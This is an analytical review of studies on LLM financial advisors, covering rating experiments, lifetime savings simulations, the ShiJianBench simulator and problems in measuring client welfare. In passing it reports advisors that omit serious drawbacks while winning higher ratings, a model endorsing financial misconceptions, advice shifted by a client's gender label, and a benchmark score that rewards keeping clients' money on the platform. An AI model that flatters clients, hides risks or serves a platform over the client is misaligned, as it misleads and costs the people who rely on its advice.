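If people could recognise good advice, their ratings would be an easy way to evaluate an advisor. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* tests whether they can, in a laboratory study with 60 of the 64 people recruited at a university. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. An LLM advisor based on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, asked the participant about their preferences and then discussed four companies' shares, one at a time. The participant ranked the four by how much they wanted to buy each.

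The researchers measured decision quality by comparing this ranking with a financial expert's. The score is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Swapping two neighbouring shares in a list of four gives 0.8.

In the first part of the study, 29 people tried two advisors in random order, one that used what it had learned in the interview and one that did not. The average score was 0.31 with the personalised advisor and 0.11 with the other. Personalisation raised the score to 0.48 when the interview had captured more than half of the investor's preferences, but the score fell to −0.23 when it had not, which suggests that the advisor was steering people towards the wrong shares. Some of that drop may instead have come from participants who misunderstood the story, since they would probably have given poor answers in the interview and also ranked the shares badly.

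Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two advisors. They gave both an average of 5.69 out of 7 for knowledge of the shares. Overall satisfaction was 5.69 for the personalised advisor and 5.35 for the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The personalised advisor scored clearly higher only on providing the financial knowledge they needed.

In the second part, 31 other people compared two personalised advisors that differed in personality:

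| | Extroverted advisor | Conscientious advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality (−1 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use it (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 7) | 5.58 | 5.27 |
| Comfort in relying on it (out of 7) | 5.15 | 5.04 |

Only the difference in willingness to use the advisor was clearly larger than chance would produce. When both advisors had correctly identified the investor's preferences, people also felt significantly more comfortable relying on the extroverted one. The extroverted advisor used more positive language and tended to omit serious drawbacks, which may explain both its appeal and its worse results.

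The study is good evidence that ratings can miss large differences in quality. It is weaker evidence that people prefer worse advice, because with so few participants, the gap in decision quality between the two personalities could be due to chance. Either result would be a problem for a company that trained its advisor on clients' approval. Larger and more capable models might make fewer mistakes in the interview, but clients wouldn't be any better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

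People's trust can also depend on who appears to be giving the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, recruited 137 customers at two branches of a German savings bank. The customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten personal loans, then received advice and decided again. Some learned that the advice came from a machine-learning model, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with the model. The researchers paid at least a tenth of the customers the actual result of one of their decisions.

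Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker was involved, after adjustment for differences in the advice. The advice was right about seven of the ten loans with or without a banker. A follow-up online experiment suggested that emotional trust was the main reason for the difference. Yang and colleagues report that customers benefited from following the advice more closely, but the same trust would have cost them money if most of the advice had been wrong.

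People may also like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. Choosing a fund depends less on personal values than donating does, so financial advice may have more effect.

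### Correcting financial misconceptions

Some bad trades start with a mistaken belief, which an advisor could try to correct before the client acts on it. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested this approach in three preregistered studies with American workers. Participants rated their agreement, from −100 to 100, with ten common misconceptions, including the idea that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy. GPT-4o then discussed each person's most strongly held misconception with them, using arguments supplied by finance professors.

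In the first study, which analysed 239 people, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement (such as "cats are better pets than dogs") that they also discussed with a chatbot. On average, people ended up unsure about the misconception rather than rejecting it. The correction lasted at least ten days among those who came back, but only 114 of 278 did. They were similar to the others in age, income and financial literacy, but people who had found the chatbot convincing may have been more willing to return.

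The second study randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation and analysed 721 of them. When the researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds, belief in the misconception fell by 49 points more than in a group that did an unrelated task. When they told it to discuss the belief neutrally, beliefs did not improve on average, and 27.6% of people became noticeably more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. Writing down their own reasons for the belief, with no chatbot, also made some people more convinced, but fewer than the neutral conversation did.

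GPT-4o's unreliability may be partly responsible. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked the model to rate the same misconceptions, it sometimes endorsed them. Newer models may be more consistent, but a chatbot that prioritizes agreeableness could still have this effect.

The 49-point figure is probably somewhat too high. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone in the persuasion group who sent fewer than three relevant messages, which left 76% of that group, compared with at least 95% of the other groups. People willing to keep talking may be easier to persuade. In the third study, arguments pitched well below a person's self-rated financial knowledge corrected beliefs by 29 points less than arguments that matched it.

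All three studies measured beliefs, and none measured what people did with their money. A client can know that selling in a crash is usually a mistake and still do it when their savings are falling. The studies also provide little evidence about panic selling. Only 10 of the 721 people in the second study discussed the misconception about picking market peaks and troughs, because few held it as their strongest.

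### What a trial of panic selling would need

No published trial appears to have had people invest their own money after advice from an LLM. The stakes in the existing experiments are tiny. In the trial by Greubel and colleagues, choosing the worse fund cost a participant less than 10 pence on average. With their life savings at stake, people might think harder before following a chatbot's advice, or they might be more frightened and follow it more readily.

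A trial of panic selling would also have to be very large. Even in October 2008, only 0.31% of households in the large American brokerage study made a panic sale. If advice halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a month like that one. The trial would have to start before the crash. A large brokerage could run one by randomly varying the advice its customers see. A less extreme outcome, such as selling a fifth of one's shares, would probably be more common, so the trial could be smaller.

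## Simulations of what happens to clients who follow AI advice

A simulation doesn't need the many participants or long wait of a real trial, because researchers can invent the clients and choose the market. Two studies from mid-2026 use simulations to examine the consequences of AI advice. One simulates Americans who do what an LLM recommends every year of their adult lives, and the other simulates Chinese fund investors who can ignore their advisor.

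### From a prompt to a lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues first recruited 1,000 American adults online and asked each to write three prompts for an AI advisor. The first described the person's finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to divide savings between shares and safer options. The researchers removed 48 responses that failed a check for AI-written text or strayed off topic. Most of the remaining 952 were short and vague. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

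To simulate the results of following the advice, the researchers used a life-cycle model, which describes how a household should save, spend and invest under uncertainty from working age to death. Clients in the model start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each year they may lose their job, change employer or get a raise. They can't borrow. Safe savings earn 2% a year after inflation, and a diversified share fund earns 6.4 percentage points more on average, with a volatility of 20%. Clients can also buy individual shares or assets such as gold and crypto, which are riskier and, by design, don't improve a diversified portfolio.

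The simulation repeats the same steps every year for 1,000 invented clients. One of them is 26, takes home $62,223 and has $24,380 saved. The program randomly picks a set of prompts written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the respondent's figures with the client's. This respondent was a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. GPT-5.2 recommended keeping a few months' expenses in cash, investing 15–25% of gross pay, choosing index funds for the long term and moving $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun.

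A second model, GPT-5 Mini, turned this advice into dollar amounts. The client would spend $44,378 and add $12,445 to diversified shares and $5,400 to cash and bonds. The program then drew the year's pay rise and investment returns at random. The client turned 27 with $43,310 and sent a new prompt written by a different respondent.

The example also seems to contain a translation error. The $5,400 is exactly twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the suggested range for fun money, so GPT-5 Mini seems to have counted that spending as savings. Errors like this would make the advice look thriftier than it was, but they probably don't explain the main results, which were very similar when GPT-5.2 gave the numbers directly.

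### Where the advice improves on what people do

About a third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and shares made up about 30% of the average respondent's savings. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned shares, which made up about 65% of savings on average. Most of the money in shares was in diversified funds. The recommended percentage began to fall at around age 45, as standard theory suggests, since an older worker has fewer years of pay left to make up for a loss.

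More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial savings, while almost all the simulated clients had more than that by age 30. This comparison makes the advice look somewhat better than it should, because the model leaves out house purchases, medical bills and existing debts, which are common reasons for a real 30-year-old to have no savings.

GPT-5.2 also responded sensibly to what people wrote. When a prompt mentioned inflation or a possible recession, the recommended saving rate rose by about 4 percentage points and the recommended percentage in shares fell by about 2. When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, the saving rate fell by about 10 points.

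Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the respondents followed the advice once, starting from their actual finances. The average percentage in shares rose by only about 5 points, compared with up to 40 points in the full simulation. Most of the improvement therefore depends on clients following the advice year after year.

### Job loss, retirement and rebalancing

The life-cycle model can also calculate the best plan for a given set of preferences. Leaving out the adjustments for survival and household size, the plan maximises the expected value of

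Σ βᵗ · cₜ^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where cₜ is spending in year t. The discount factor β measures patience, and a β of 0.96 means that spending next year counts 4% less than the same spending today. The parameter γ measures dislike of risk. Someone with a γ of 5.3 would accept about $45,300 a year for certain in place of an even chance of $40,000 or $60,000.

Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice was best explained by preferences with a moderate γ of 5.3 and a β of 1.034. That β is very strange, because it describes a person who would always rather spend money next year than this year. Clients who followed the advice built up more than $1 million by retirement, but they gave up a good deal of spending to do so. On average, those still employed in their early sixties spent about $53,000 a year, while the same people spent about $99,000 in the life-cycle model's own solution.

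The advice remained frugal in retirement. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of the client's savings, a popular rule of thumb for making money last. Almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew so little. Some caution may be wise, since the model leaves out nursing-home bills and the wish to leave money to one's children. But many clients would end up like the retiree who dies at 90 with a large untouched account and whose realised outcome is better than their realised welfare.

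The most serious failure came after a job loss. Income fell by about half, and recommended spending fell by about as much, even for clients with plenty of savings. Unemployed clients in their fifties had about $1.2 million on average, but the advice was to spend about $25,000 a year, only $3,000 more than their unemployment benefits. In the life-cycle model, spending barely fell because people drew on their savings.

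The way the researchers assigned prompts may have contributed to this. They matched clients with respondents by employment status, age and income, but not by wealth. A client with $1.2 million could send a prompt written by an unemployed person struggling to pay the rent. The program would update any figures in the prompt but keep the writer's worries. Adding the client's full finances to the prompt made little difference, and GPT-5.2 may still have been responding to the writer's tone.

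A test with a different prompt fits this explanation. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 an "academic" prompt that listed the client's finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told it to act as an advisor trained in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, clients' spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster, they spent more in retirement, and the implied β dropped to 0.99. Most people don't know how to write such a prompt. Choukhmane says in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that "regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is."

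Neither kind of prompt led to much rebalancing. Suppose a client has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and shares rise by 20%. The portfolio drifts from 60% to 64% in shares, and rebalancing would bring it back to 60%. GPT-5.2 mostly recommended where to put new savings and left existing investments alone, so clients' portfolios moved almost one for one with the market. Real households undo about half of this drift, according to earlier research that Choukhmane and colleagues cite.

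In a crash, the same habit has the effect of telling the client to hold. If shares fell by 30%, the proportion of the client's portfolio in shares would fall to 51%, and a robo-advisor that rebalanced would buy about $7,200 more shares. The client would miss that purchase but would at least not sell. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, shared all these weaknesses.

### Differences between clients

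The researchers then ran the simulation again with prompts from only one group at a time. Incomes, job losses and market returns were the same in each run, so any difference in wealth came from the prompts and the model's replies.

| Prompts by | Compared with prompts by | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | People who answered all five correctly | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in shares |
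| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | 4.3% less saved |
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in shares |

Lower wealth in the table doesn't always mean that AI advice left a client worse off. By the life-cycle model's standard, GPT-5.2 advised everyone to save too much. It advised people new to AI to save a little less, which may have brought them closer to the best plan. The differences in shares are harder to defend, particularly if GPT-5.2 was reacting to the client's gender.

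To test for that, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. When the label was the same, the model recommended putting 0.96 percentage points less in diversified shares for prompts written by women than for those written by men. Changing the label from male to female on the same prompt lowered the recommendation by another 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the combined 1.50-point gap therefore came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the label.

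This split applies to one year's investment advice. Vereckey and MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) both apply it to the gap in wealth at 60, but the experiment did not measure the split for that gap.

Men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, and women more often mentioned debt and safe deposits, so some of the difference in advice may reflect what clients wanted. The effect of gender labels is more troubling. GPT-5.2 may have assumed that women prefer less risk or have less secure incomes, in which case it should have told the client about that assumption or asked whether it was true. It may also have been repeating a stereotype from its training data. Labels for race had no clear effect, but developers may have trained the model to ignore statements as explicit as "I am Black", and it could still react to subtler cues.

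### Clients who always obey

A simulated client who lives to 89 follows 68 annual recommendations exactly, without ever forgetting, overspending or selling in a panic. Choukhmane and colleagues state that their results show the effect of following advice, not of receiving it. The simulation is a much better test of recommendations than the audits of single answers, because it shows how small tendencies in the advice add up over decades. But it can't show whether the client who sold at $7,000 would have followed the advice.

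The assumption that clients follow advice fully also affects how good the advice looks. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a high savings target might be a sensible form of paternalism if people tend to fall short of their targets. A client told to save 20% who manages 12% could end up close to the right amount. The South Korean participants who moved only partway towards an AI's portfolio suggest that partial compliance is common, so the best advice for a client who follows it fully may be wrong for most clients. Nobody has rerun the simulation with clients who follow only part of the advice, although this would be easy.

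The clients' questions don't respond to the market either, because the program picks prompts by age, income and employment status. After a 30% crash, a simulated client is no more likely than before to ask whether to sell everything. A real client might ask that, and might also describe themselves as more cautious than usual. The audits found that such a description can change the advice a great deal.

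The program also gives each client a prompt from a different writer every year. A simulated client may sound like a nervous saver at 40 and a keen crypto investor at 41, and over a lifetime these differences largely cancel out. Real people are more consistent, so actual clients' results probably vary more than the simulation suggests.

These omissions are large compared with the effects in the table. Only a minority of clients panic and sell, but a sale as costly as the one in the opening example would reduce their wealth by 22%, about four or five times the gaps between groups.

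Choukhmane and colleagues cite some early evidence from real clients, a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of people who used an AI-powered investment adviser. The investors acted on its recommendations, but those who intervened more had worse risk-adjusted returns. Less skilled investors may intervene more, so this doesn't prove that the interventions caused the worse returns.

### Investors who can ignore the advisor

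Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ShiJianBench*, tried to simulate clients who decide for themselves. Several of them work at the Chinese technology company Tencent. ShiJianBench runs day by day through the actual prices of about 2,000 Chinese mutual funds from February 2021 to January 2026. Its 27 invented investors cover every combination of three attitudes to risk, three levels of financial literacy and three levels of wealth, and all of them start with only cash.

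Each investor consists of four language-model agents with different roles. The Sentinel looks for ways to avoid losses, the Hedonist for gains, and the Socialite for what other people are doing. Each gives a probability for every possible action and a level of confidence. The agents challenge one another's reasoning and revise their answers, and then the Executive combines them. The probability of action a is proportional to

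Σ wₖ · αₖ · qₖ(a),

where qₖ(a) is the probability from agent k, αₖ is the agent's confidence, and wₖ is a weight that depends on the situation.

Suppose the market has dropped and the investor's choice to sell or hold depends only on the Sentinel and the Hedonist, weighted equally. The Sentinel gives selling a probability of 80%, with a confidence of 0.9. The Hedonist gives it 10%, with a confidence of 0.3. Selling scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75 and holding scores 0.45, so the investor sells with a probability of about 63%. If a reassuring message from the advisor cut the Sentinel's confidence to 0.4, that probability would fall to 50%, so the advisor would have helped even though the investor might still sell.

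When the agents disagree strongly, the investor is more likely to hold or to consult the advisor. The advisor receives the conversation, the investor's profile and portfolio, and a market summary, but not the agents' reasoning. Its reply changes the investor's beliefs about risk, and the investor then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The agents remember past decisions and their results, so a bad experience can affect later choices.

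### How realistic are the investors?

Gong and colleagues adjusted the simulator to match the trading of 7,199 real users, using 80% of them to set it up and the other 20% to test it. They compared how risky people's portfolios were, how much more often people bought on the best 5% of market days than on other days, and how much more often they sold on the worst 5%.

The simulator scored 0.88 out of 1 for overall realism, but half the weight in that score is on GPT-4o's rating of whether the invented investors' conversations were plausible and consistent, which was 0.97. The three measures of behaviour averaged lower, at about 0.80, including 0.79 for selling on bad days.

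Even a perfect score for selling would leave a lot unknown, because the measure counts only whether someone sold anything on a bad day. Selling 5% of a portfolio counts the same as selling all of it. The measure also leaves out whether the seller ever bought back, which made a large difference to the American households that panic-sold.

The larger problem is that none of the three measures concerns advice. The real users' records show how people traded when the market moved, but Gong and colleagues didn't use them to check how people respond to an advisor's message. A simulator could match all 7,199 users' trading exactly and still be wrong about whether a calm explanation stops a frightened person from selling. The simulated investors are also language models, which may be easier to persuade with a well-written paragraph than a person who has just lost a third of their savings.

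### Scoring an advisor against no advisor

ShiJianBench measures an advisor's effect by running the same simulated investor through the same market twice, once with the advisor and once without. In one example, a cautious investor has 200,000 yuan, with 65% in funds, and wants more cash but is afraid of selling just before prices rise. The advisor suggests selling in two steps, and the investor sells 25,000 yuan of funds that day. Without the advisor, the investor does nothing. Studies of real accounts can't make this comparison, because each person goes through a given market only once.

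An advisor that breaks a compliance rule in any conversation, for instance by guaranteeing a profit, gets a total score of zero. Otherwise the total is

total = 0.7 × investor outcome + 0.2 × business value + 0.1 × content.

| Score | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Investor outcome | Improvement in average daily return (60%) and in maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a previous peak (40%) |
| Business value | Influence on the investor (30%), whether the investor is still active after 90 days (35%), and deposits and how long they stay (35%) |
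| Content | Personalisation (70%) and accuracy (30%), as graded by GPT-4o |

The total therefore rewards an advisor for benefiting the platform as well as the client. Half of the influence score depends on whether the investor makes the recommended trade and half on their satisfaction, so it can rise when clients happily follow bad advice. Gong and colleagues set the total's weights by averaging two sets, one from the investor's point of view, which gives business value no weight, and one from the platform's, which gives it 40%. Training an advisor on this total would partly train it to keep customers' money on the platform.

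### Better messages, similar outcomes

Gong and colleagues tested five LLMs and three rule-based advisors. Two of the LLMs, Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT, are smaller models specialised in finance. The neutral rule-based advisor gives only facts about the market and the investor's account. The generic one adds standard warnings about diversification and risk. The personalised one gets the same information about the investor as the LLMs do, and applies fixed suitability and risk-control rules. All eight advisors passed the compliance test.

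| Advisor, from best to worst investor outcome | Investor outcome | Content | Business value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised rule | 64.85 | 56.28 | 50.34 | 61.09 |
| GPT-5 | 64.10 | 68.17 | 50.43 | 61.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.09 | 80.98 | 50.23 | 63.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.08 | 76.69 | 50.75 | 62.68 |
| Neutral rule | 60.99 | 15.37 | 48.67 | 53.96 |
| Generic rule | 60.49 | 20.84 | 48.38 | 54.10 |
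| FinGPT-MT | 58.88 | 41.71 | 50.83 | 55.55 |
| Fin-R1 | 58.66 | 51.04 | 51.13 | 56.39 |

Content scores ranged from 15 to 81, while investor-outcome scores ranged from 58.7 to 64.9. The personalised rule had the best outcome score, although DeepSeek V4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 all scored much higher on content. Those three models differed by almost 13 points on content but only 0.02 on outcomes. Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT scored well above the neutral rule on content, but their investors did worse than those who received only facts. Fin-R1 had the worst outcome score and the best score for business value.

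DeepSeek V4 leads the personalised rule by 1.92 points overall, entirely because of its content score, which adds 2.47 points while the other two scores subtract 0.55. If we ignore business value, a weight of about 3% on content is enough to put DeepSeek V4 ahead. Gong and colleagues report that the ranking of the LLMs stayed the same under several other sets of weights, but all the sets they list give content at least 10%. They also find that the same models lead when they change the simulator, but this check has a similar limitation, because content scores depend mainly on what the advisor writes.

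The narrow range of outcome scores is hard to interpret. ShiJianBench converts returns and drawdowns to a 100-point scale using constants that the paper doesn't give, so six points could represent a trivial amount of money or a large one. Readers also can't tell what score an advisor would get for making no difference. If that score is 50, a natural choice, then all eight advisors helped, but readers can't confirm this from the table alone.

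The order of the advisors doesn't depend on the scale, but it may depend on chance. The table gives averages over five runs with no margin of error, and the personalised rule leads the best LLM by only 0.75 points. All the runs also use the same five years of prices. The investors start in cash in February 2021, at the beginning of what Gong and colleagues classify as a bear market lasting until October 2022. That start date would have favoured an advisor that made them slow to invest, while a start in a rising market might have favoured a bolder one.

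Good content may still partly predict good outcomes. The correlation between content and outcome scores across the eight advisors is about 0.64, though with so few advisors this could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that, at least in this simulator, advice can read much better without improving the investor's outcome.

Gong and colleagues also don't report how often the investors in ShiJianBench panicked and sold everything in a falling market, whether an advisor talked them out of it, or how soon they bought back. The simulator records every trade, so the researchers could presumably work this out.

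### Checking the simulations against real clients

Both simulations could be tested further without real clients. Choukhmane and colleagues could make a tenth of their simulated clients sell after a large market fall and measure how much of the wealth remains. They could also match prompts to clients by wealth, which would show whether the harsh advice after a job loss comes from the model or from worries in prompts that don't fit the client's wealth. Gong and colleagues could start their investors on different dates or run them through other countries' markets. If the personalised rule still came first, its lead would be much more convincing.

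Other parts of the results depend on facts about people that only real data can supply. For the American study, the most important fact is how much of the advice clients follow, and whether they follow less of it when markets fall or they lose their jobs. An AI company with access to users' accounts could measure this by comparing its recommendations with what users did. It could also give a random half of its users a better template for describing their finances, and check whether those who lost their jobs used their savings better than those in the other half who lost theirs.

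ShiJianBench makes predictions that a platform could test fairly quickly. Gong and colleagues accept that it can't replace a study of real investors, but such a study wouldn't have to wait for a crash, because the worst 5% of trading days come to about twelve a year. A platform could randomly assign customers to different advisors, or to none, and compare how often they sell on those days with the simulator's predictions. A wrong prediction would be a good reason not to trust the simulator about crashes, but a correct one wouldn't show that it is right about them, since customers who stay calm on an ordinary bad day may still panic in a crash.

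## Can a client's realised welfare be measured?

A platform that randomly assigned customers to different advisors would still have to decide whose clients had done better. The answer depends on what clients want from their money, which economists dispute, and on how much of each result was luck. Luck is the bigger obstacle, and for some comparisons researchers would need more than a century of returns to separate luck from the advisor's effect.

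### Four measures and two advisors

Suppose two advisors each take on clients who have $100,000 and want $120,000 in ten years to pay off a mortgage. Advisor A recommends mostly shares, and the portfolio has an even chance of ending at $250,000 or $80,000. Advisor B recommends a safer portfolio, which has an even chance of ending at $125,000 or $145,000.

| Measure | Advisor A | Advisor B | Better advisor |
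|---|---|---|---|
| Average final wealth | $165,000 | $135,000 | A |
| Dollar-weighted return, all clients pooled | 5.1% a year | 3.0% a year | A |
| Chance of reaching $120,000 | 50% | 100% | B |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 1 | $141,400 | $134,600 | A |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 2 | $121,200 | $134,300 | B |

The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum a client would value as much as the gamble. It depends on γ, the client's dislike of risk in the life-cycle model. When γ is 1, the certainty equivalent is the geometric mean of the two outcomes, which for A is √(250,000 × 80,000) = $141,400. When γ is 2, it is the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/250,000 + 1/80,000) = $121,200. The two advisors' portfolios have the same certainty equivalent when γ is about 1.3. When γ is 5.3, the value that best fitted GPT-5.2's advice in the American simulation, A's portfolio is worth about $93,800 to the client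 and B's about $133,100.

Average wealth and dollar-weighted return agree here because nobody adds or withdraws money. If B also persuaded its clients to pay in another $40,000 each after five years, their average final wealth would rise to about $181,000, well above A's, while their dollar-weighted return would stay at about 3.0%. Neither figure shows whether the clients could spare the $40,000, so an advisor judged by final wealth can improve its result by persuading clients to save too much.

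Progress towards a goal is easier to explain to clients, but the result depends heavily on where the goal is set. If the mortgage were $150,000, A's clients would still have a 50% chance of paying it off and B's would have none. The measure also treats a client who misses by $1,000 the same as one who loses everything.

The certainty equivalent comes closest to measuring welfare, particularly when researchers apply it to lifetime spending instead of wealth on one date. But calculating it requires the probabilities of all the results a client could have had, and each client gets only one result. Researchers would have to estimate those probabilities from many clients' results, and clients who invest over the same ten years face the same market. If those years were good, all of A's clients would have $250,000 and A's portfolio would look perfectly safe.

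A measure of welfare can include peace of mind if someone puts a price on it. In the example, a client with a γ of 1 who would give up more than $6,800 of final wealth to avoid ten years of worry is better off with B. Greig and colleagues estimate that a reassuring human advisor is worth 9.6% of a client's initial wealth, which suggests that such prices can be large. Rossi and Utkus found that Vanguard's clients spent less time managing their investments after joining, but tended to log in more often for a quick look at their wealth, which could be a sign of comfort or of worry.

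A client may also feel secure only because they mistakenly believe their savings can't fall. It seems wrong to credit an advisor with that comfort, so anyone surveying how clients feel also needs to ask what they think could happen to their money.

### Do clients' choices show what is good for them?

Many economists measure welfare by what people choose. On that view, the client who sold at $7,000 preferred cash to shares, and an advisor who prevented the sale would have made the client worse off. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) disagree in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, which distinguishes *revealed preferences*, the tastes that would explain what someone does, from *normative preferences*, which represent the person's actual interests.

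"How Are Preferences Revealed?" argues that people's choices are most likely to differ from their actual interests when they passively accept a default, face a complicated choice, have little experience of it, are the target of marketing, or must weigh present costs against later benefits. Retirement saving shows how much a default matters. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% if they had to opt out. The enrolment method is unlikely to have changed what half the workforce wanted for retirement.

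Their example of choices over time uses an investment that costs 4 units of happiness and brings 6 units one period later. Suppose a person gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. Planning ahead, they value the investment at −2 + 3 = 1 and intend to make it. When the day comes, they value it at −4 + 3 = −1 and decide against it. The person has two conflicting sets of preferences, and an observer can't tell from their choices which set an advisor should serve.

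Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to estimate normative preferences. Researchers can build a model that separates mistakes from tastes, require people to make an active choice, or give more weight to what people do after long experience. They can also average many people's choices so that random errors cancel out, ask people what they want, or look at what well-informed people choose. None of the six is reliable alone. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none of them did. Their answers could reflect their real goals or just what they thought they ought to say.

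Panic selling is a difficult case for these methods. Most people live through few crashes, so few have much experience of them. The choices of informed people don't clearly favour holding on. In the American brokerage study, households that rated their own knowledge as excellent sold in the crisis more often than others. Beshears and colleagues would give more weight to years of relevant education than to self-rated knowledge, but people with jobs in finance were also over-represented among the sellers.

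Asking the client more than once seems the most promising approach. Suppose a client says in a calm year that they want to hold their shares through any crash, sells during the next crash, and a year later wishes they hadn't. Two of these three judgements favour holding, and the client made both when not frightened, so it is reasonable to count the sale as a loss. If the client is still glad they sold, they may have learned how much risk they can stand. One weakness of this method is that people are more likely to regret a sale if prices have recovered.

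The opposing worry is that anyone who overrides people's choices will substitute their own tastes. Beshears and colleagues largely share this worry, and would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism if they had to pick one. They favour official advice only where the different methods roughly agree and people remain free to ignore it. The same rule would suit an AI advisor fairly well. If a client had earlier asked the advisor to argue against panicked sales, it could do so, but it could not refuse to carry out the sale.

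### How many clients, and how many years

Suppose everyone agreed to use returns. A platform assigns clients at random to two advisors for one year. Clients' returns vary independently around their group's average, with a standard deviation σ of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

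clients. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%.

If one advisor's clients earn 1.2 points more than another's, which is Morningstar's return gap, detecting the difference requires about 1,090 clients per group. If they earn 0.10 points more, which is Fulkerson and colleagues' estimate of the cost of bad timing, it requires about 156,800 per group. Both figures assume that the better advisor eliminates the whole loss. If the advisor eliminated half of it, detecting the difference would require four times as many clients, or about 627,000 per group for the smaller estimate.

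A large platform has that many customers. The assumption that clients' returns are independent is a more serious problem, because they all invest in the same market. If one advisor's clients hold 30 percentage points more in shares than another's, and the market's volatility is 16% a year, market luck will make the two groups' returns differ by about 0.30 × 16 = 4.8 points in a typical year. Adding clients doesn't reduce this difference, because each new client is exposed to the same market movements as the rest of the group.

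Only a longer trial would help. After T years, the standard error of the average yearly difference is 4.8/√T points, so a 1.2-point effect reaches twice its standard error after (2 × 4.8 / 1.2)² = 64 years. Even then, the researchers would have only about an even chance of a significant result, and an 80% chance would take about 125 years. These figures assume that each year's market return is independent of the last. They also ignore differences between individual clients, which would matter little in a large trial.

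The Sharpe ratio, which divides return by risk, also needs a long record. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) notes that the ratio is closely related to the t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. The t-test needs a long record for the same reason.

The group with more shares should also earn more on average. With the 6.4-point premium for shares in the American simulation, holding 30 percentage points more of a portfolio in shares would add about 1.9 points a year to returns. That is more than the 1.2-point effect, and it is a reward for bearing risk rather than a sign of better advice.

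### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their results even when the results give them no new information. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life but that kills 8% of patients. The students knew the risk was the same in both versions of the case, but they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

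Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. The effect is probably larger, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In a later experiment, participants who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected theirs. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 people, who saw only one version each.

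Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be relevant to judging a decision. If a judge can't see what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. People can also use results to learn about probabilities they were unsure of, much as they can learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it.

The first of these reasons is weaker for a chatbot than for a human advisor. A human may have noticed that a client was drunk or grieving, and nobody can check that afterwards. A chatbot's conversation and the account data it read are on record, so a reviewer can usually judge the recommendation on the same facts. The second reason is stronger for a chatbot, because one model advises many thousands of clients. If most of the clients it classified as "comfortable with risk" sold in the first bad month, its way of assessing risk tolerance is wrong, and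 only the outcomes could have revealed that.

### How an advisor can improve its score without giving better advice

An advisor judged by results has an incentive to choose easy clients. A firm that turned away everyone flagged by the brokerage study's neural network would cut the next month's rate of panic sales by about 60% without improving its advice.

If an AI advisor were scored on how much its clients' finances improved, the firm would want clients who start with bad portfolios. Rossi and Utkus found that people with high fees, volatile portfolios and few international holdings were the most likely to join Vanguard's service and the least likely to leave. This is good for those clients, but it means their average improvement overstates what the service would do for everyone else.

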